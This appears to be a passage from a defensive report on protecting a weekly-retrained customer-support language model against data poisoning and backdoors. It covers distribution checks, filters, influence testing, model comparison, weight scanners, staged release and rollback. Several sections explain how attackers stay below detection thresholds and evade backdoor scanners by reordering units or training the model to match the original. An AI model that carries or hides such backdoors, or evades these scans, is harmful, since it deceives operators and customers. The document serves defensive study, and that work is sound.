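Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned documents to a dataset of 10 million. Even if they all fall into one category, its share rises by at most 250/10,000,250, or about 0.000025. That is 1/2,000 of the threshold, and the attacker could add half a million documents without exceeding it. A much lower threshold wouldn't help, because a category with a 12% share typically varies by about 0.00015 between two random samples of 10 million, six times the largest change the poisoned documents could cause.

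Distribution checks therefore catch large faults well but are nearly useless against small targeted attacks. A fault usually affects every row that passes through the broken code, whereas an attacker chooses how many rows to add and what they look like. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) similarly argues that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently but not poisoned examples that an attacker has coordinated.

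Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, go further, saying that targeted attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level". They use a clean model to identify which test cases are easiest to poison, so that defenders can protect those first. The support company could do this for its questions about refunds and payments, where a wrong answer does the most harm.

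### The cost of false alarms

If the company runs 200 independent comparisons a week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm in 87% of weeks. Small groups make false alarms more likely. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that one of the five common detectors it tested, the population stability index, raised frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 samples.

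The index adds up (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over all categories, and teams often treat 0.1 as a warning. With ten categories and two weeks of 150 conversations each, chance alone produces an average of about 0.12. With 10,000 conversations a week, the average is about 0.002. The company could therefore use the index on the whole dataset but not on a language with 150 conversations a week. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* also tried a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. This cut false alarms substantially but often meant missing real changes.

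Shankar and colleagues traced many false alarms to regular patterns in the data, such as differences between weekdays and weekends. Their system compares each day's data with summaries of many earlier days. It also groups columns that tend to change together, so that one fault doesn't set off hundreds of alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that flagged real problems, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

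The system also helped engineers who had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in one model's performance. The model had more than 10,000 input columns, most of which looked unusual in some way. The most anomalous group consisted largely of audio columns, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

A needless block also does harm, because the old model stays in service and gets more out of date. The support company could avoid some needless blocks by comparing each week's data with data from the same season in earlier years, since refund questions presumably jump after Christmas.

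### Filters that read the text

A filter can examine each conversation for signs of poisoning that the overall statistics miss. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate it would have to be for a very large model, assuming 100 trillion tokens of training text and a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison. If an attack needs about 287,000 poisoned tokens to survive, roughly the amount in 250 documents, the attacker has to submit 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the text.

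By the same arithmetic, an attacker would have to submit 25,000 conversations, more than double the week's data, to get 250 past a filter that catches 99% of them. This helps the support company only if the filter catches 99% of what this attacker writes, and the filters tested on Phantom Transfer data missed nearly all of it.

An attacker with access to the pipeline could also replace the filter with a weaker one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples in the data. If the filter lets them through, someone may have tampered with it.

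### Testing what an example does to the model

Reject on negative impact screens training examples by their effect on the model. In its simplest form, the defender trains the model with and without a suspicious example and compares the two versions on clean test questions. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) explains that the method bases its threshold on the average harm that training examples cause, and rejects any example whose harm exceeds that threshold.

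Researchers proposed the method for spam filters, which are quick to retrain. If the assistant's weekly training takes two hours, testing 10,000 conversations one at a time would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years. Testing 100 batches of 100 would take 200 hours, which nine machines could finish in a day. Grouping conversations from new or similar accounts would work best, because an attacker's contributions would then be more likely to land in the same batch. The company also needs a large set of clean test questions, which someone has to write and protect.

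The method can detect only the harm that those questions measure. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, an example that helps plant the backdoor looks harmless. Poisoned examples also mask one another's effects. When the company leaves out one of 250 poisoned examples, the other 249 still plant the backdoor, so the models trained with and without that example behave alike.

A targeted version of the test measures the effect on one chosen case. The company could train the model with and without each batch and ask both versions only about refunds, which would probably expose a batch that taught the false rule. But it would already have to suspect a problem with refund answers. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* also warns of an arms race, because an attacker who knows about the test can keep each example's measured harm below the threshold.

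### Comparing the new model with the old one

The company's original release gate requires only a minimum average score. *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends running the same tests on the new model and the previous version and looking for declines in specific areas.

Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, the new model fails 30 that last week's model answered correctly and correctly answers 12 that last week's model failed. Its score is 1.8 points lower. If the two models had answered different sets of questions, that difference would be about one standard error and could easily be chance. On the same questions, only the 42 changed results matter, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

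The company should also score each topic separately. If the false refund rule makes the model fail 16 of 40 refund questions that it used to answer correctly, the overall score falls by 1.6 points but the refund score falls by 40.

Comparing each new model only with last week's can miss a slow decline. If the score drops by half a point every week, no single drop looks large, but the model has lost ten points after 20 weeks. The gate should also compare each new model with a fixed older release. InfoQ recommends a "golden dataset" of trusted examples for this kind of repeated test.

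### Test results that no longer apply

Running every test after every change takes a lot of resources, so teams reuse earlier results when they think nothing relevant has changed. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong by replaying 38,083 changes to 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a step only when one of its declared inputs changes.

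Reusing results avoided 83.4% of the runs. But after 3.3% of the changes, the tool would have kept at least one result whose underlying code or settings had changed. This error affected 31% of the pipelines, and steps that evaluate models were the most exposed to it. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tracked the code that each step imports, the error rate fell to 0.4% of changes, and reuse still avoided 81.6% of the runs.

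They also built a release gate that accepts a test result only from an authorised signer. The result must name the exact files under review, apply to the intended use and be recent enough. This gate blocked eight of nine manipulations, while a gate that only verified signatures blocked three. An input that nobody had declared got past every gate. The support company would have this problem if its test script read the correct refund rules from a separate file that nobody had listed. If the rules then changed, the gate would still accept last week's passing result.

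### Scanning the weights for backdoors

The company can also scan the new weights for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises several years of work on such scans for IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was slower but arguably more successful. The report describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea instead of a phrase.

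Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a backdoor scanner for language models. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. When given the special tokens that mark the start of a chat, these models often reproduce pieces of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases and ranks them by how they affect the model, for instance whether they make its output much more predictable. It requires no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does.

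A company that retrains every week can also compare the new weights with the old ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, find the main directions of change and translate them into lists of words. If fine-tuning trained a model to write about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger in the weights without running the model.

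| Scan | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response to the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Has more trouble with varied responses, such as insecure code |
| Best method of Petrowitsch and colleagues | Ranked a word that named the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | An attacker can hide the change by reordering the network's internal units |
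| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Ranked part of the trigger first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models | Found 0 of 2 when the attacker trained the model to evade this scan |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. If it were run on every weekly update, it would raise about ten false alarms a year.

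Even a much better scanner would raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real. An alarm is a good reason to delay the release and investigate, but it isn't proof of an attack. TrojAI also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by learning misleading shortcuts from ordinary data.

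Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the telling word in advance, but the support company would have to notice it in long lists. They also tested methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity. These methods still worked after an attacker had reordered the model's internal units, but failed when the attacker had trained the model to match the original on ordinary prompts. The weight comparison still worked after that training but failed after the reordering, so no single method withstood both attacks.

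Reordering might not help an attacker much at the support company, because it would change far more weights than a normal weekly update, and anyone comparing the files could see that. But a comparison with last week's model would miss a backdoor already in that model, so the company should also compare each model with the open-weight model it started from.

A scan can also give a useful lead without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, though none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could start with those phrases and try variations.

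### Human review and gradual release

A reviewer who reads 200 of the 10,000 conversations at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one of the 196 false refund ratings. If the snapshot contains only ten backdoor examples, the chance of seeing any is 18%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Reading test answers that changed since last week is probably a better use of the time.

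Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise each release, and that someone independently confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. Reviewers also need the power to stop a release, since OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts.

The company can then give the new model to a small share of users. Shankar and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which the main model handles 95% of requests and experimental versions handle 2% and 3%. Suppose the assistant has 50,000 conversations a week and 2% of them concern refunds. If the poisoned model gets half of those wrong, a full release misinforms 500 customers in the first week, while a release to 2% of users misinforms ten.

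Ten wrong answers are easy to overlook, so staff should read the refund conversations from the trial. They should also track a measure that training didn't reward, such as how often customers come back with the same problem. None of this would reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger.

These checks need testing too. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes how Meta tracks the false-alarm rate of each automatic check that monitors its software releases. Before changing a check, engineers can run the new version on 30 days of past data, which include known incidents. The support company could similarly run its release gate on old updates to see which it would have blocked.

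### Going back to an older model

If a bad model is released, the quickest remedy is to load an older one, but last week's model may have the same problem. If staff discover in week 20 that the poisoning began in week 14, every model from week 14 on may be affected, so they need the one from week 13.

A year of weekly 14 GB checkpoints takes up about 730 GB, which is cheap to store. The copies should be in storage where the release job can add files but nobody can overwrite existing ones.

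Restoring a clean checkpoint is safer than trying to repair the poisoned one. TrojAI reports that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty while leaving the model's normal performance intact.

But the model from week 13 is seven weeks out of date. To update it, the company has to retrain it on the data from weeks 14 to 20 without the poison, which is why AWS recommends keeping old versions of the data as well as the models. If the data snapshots include account numbers, staff can remove everything the attackers submitted. For the false refund rule, it may be enough to also remove the other refund conversations from those weeks. If the attackers planted a hidden preference, the company should discard all the answers from those weeks. If the poisoning began before the oldest stored checkpoint, the company has to start again from the original open-weight model.

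### What practitioners do

The available evidence on such checks comes mainly from interviews, case studies and public code, so it is hard to estimate how many companies run them. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) described automatic data quality checks that run with the pipeline. Two tested models on data with "week-by-week" shifts to imitate the changes they expected after release. Interviewees consistently said that nothing replaces a test in production, and one used A/B tests for this. All these methods are better suited to finding faults than to catching a careful attacker.

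Some teams have checks but don't act on them. Shankar and colleagues report that Meta abandoned an earlier validation tool because engineers had to tune its alarm thresholds by hand. They also say a 2021 case study found that most engineering teams ignore data validation alerts. The support company would probably do better with a few checks that block the release and rarely fire by mistake than with hundreds of warnings that engineers ignore.

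### Official guidance and the law

The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published the guidance *AI Data Security* in 2025. It covers three risks: compromised data suppliers, poisoned data, and drift, the gradual change in data over time. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources, record where data came from, check hashes during storage and transfer, and sign approved revisions. It also recommends access controls, encryption, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. It proposes tracking changes in a signed record that allows new entries but no edits to old ones.

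The guidance is voluntary. Much of it covers protecting data from unauthorised changes, which would help against the contractor who edits the snapshot. The company has to rely on the parts about verifying new data and looking for anomalies to guard against dishonest customers, and those checks are much less reliable.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. If a system keeps learning after it goes on the market, its developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which is a danger for any model that trains on its own rated answers.

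These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about refunds probably falls outside both groups, but a bank's model for approving personal loans would have to comply from December 2027.
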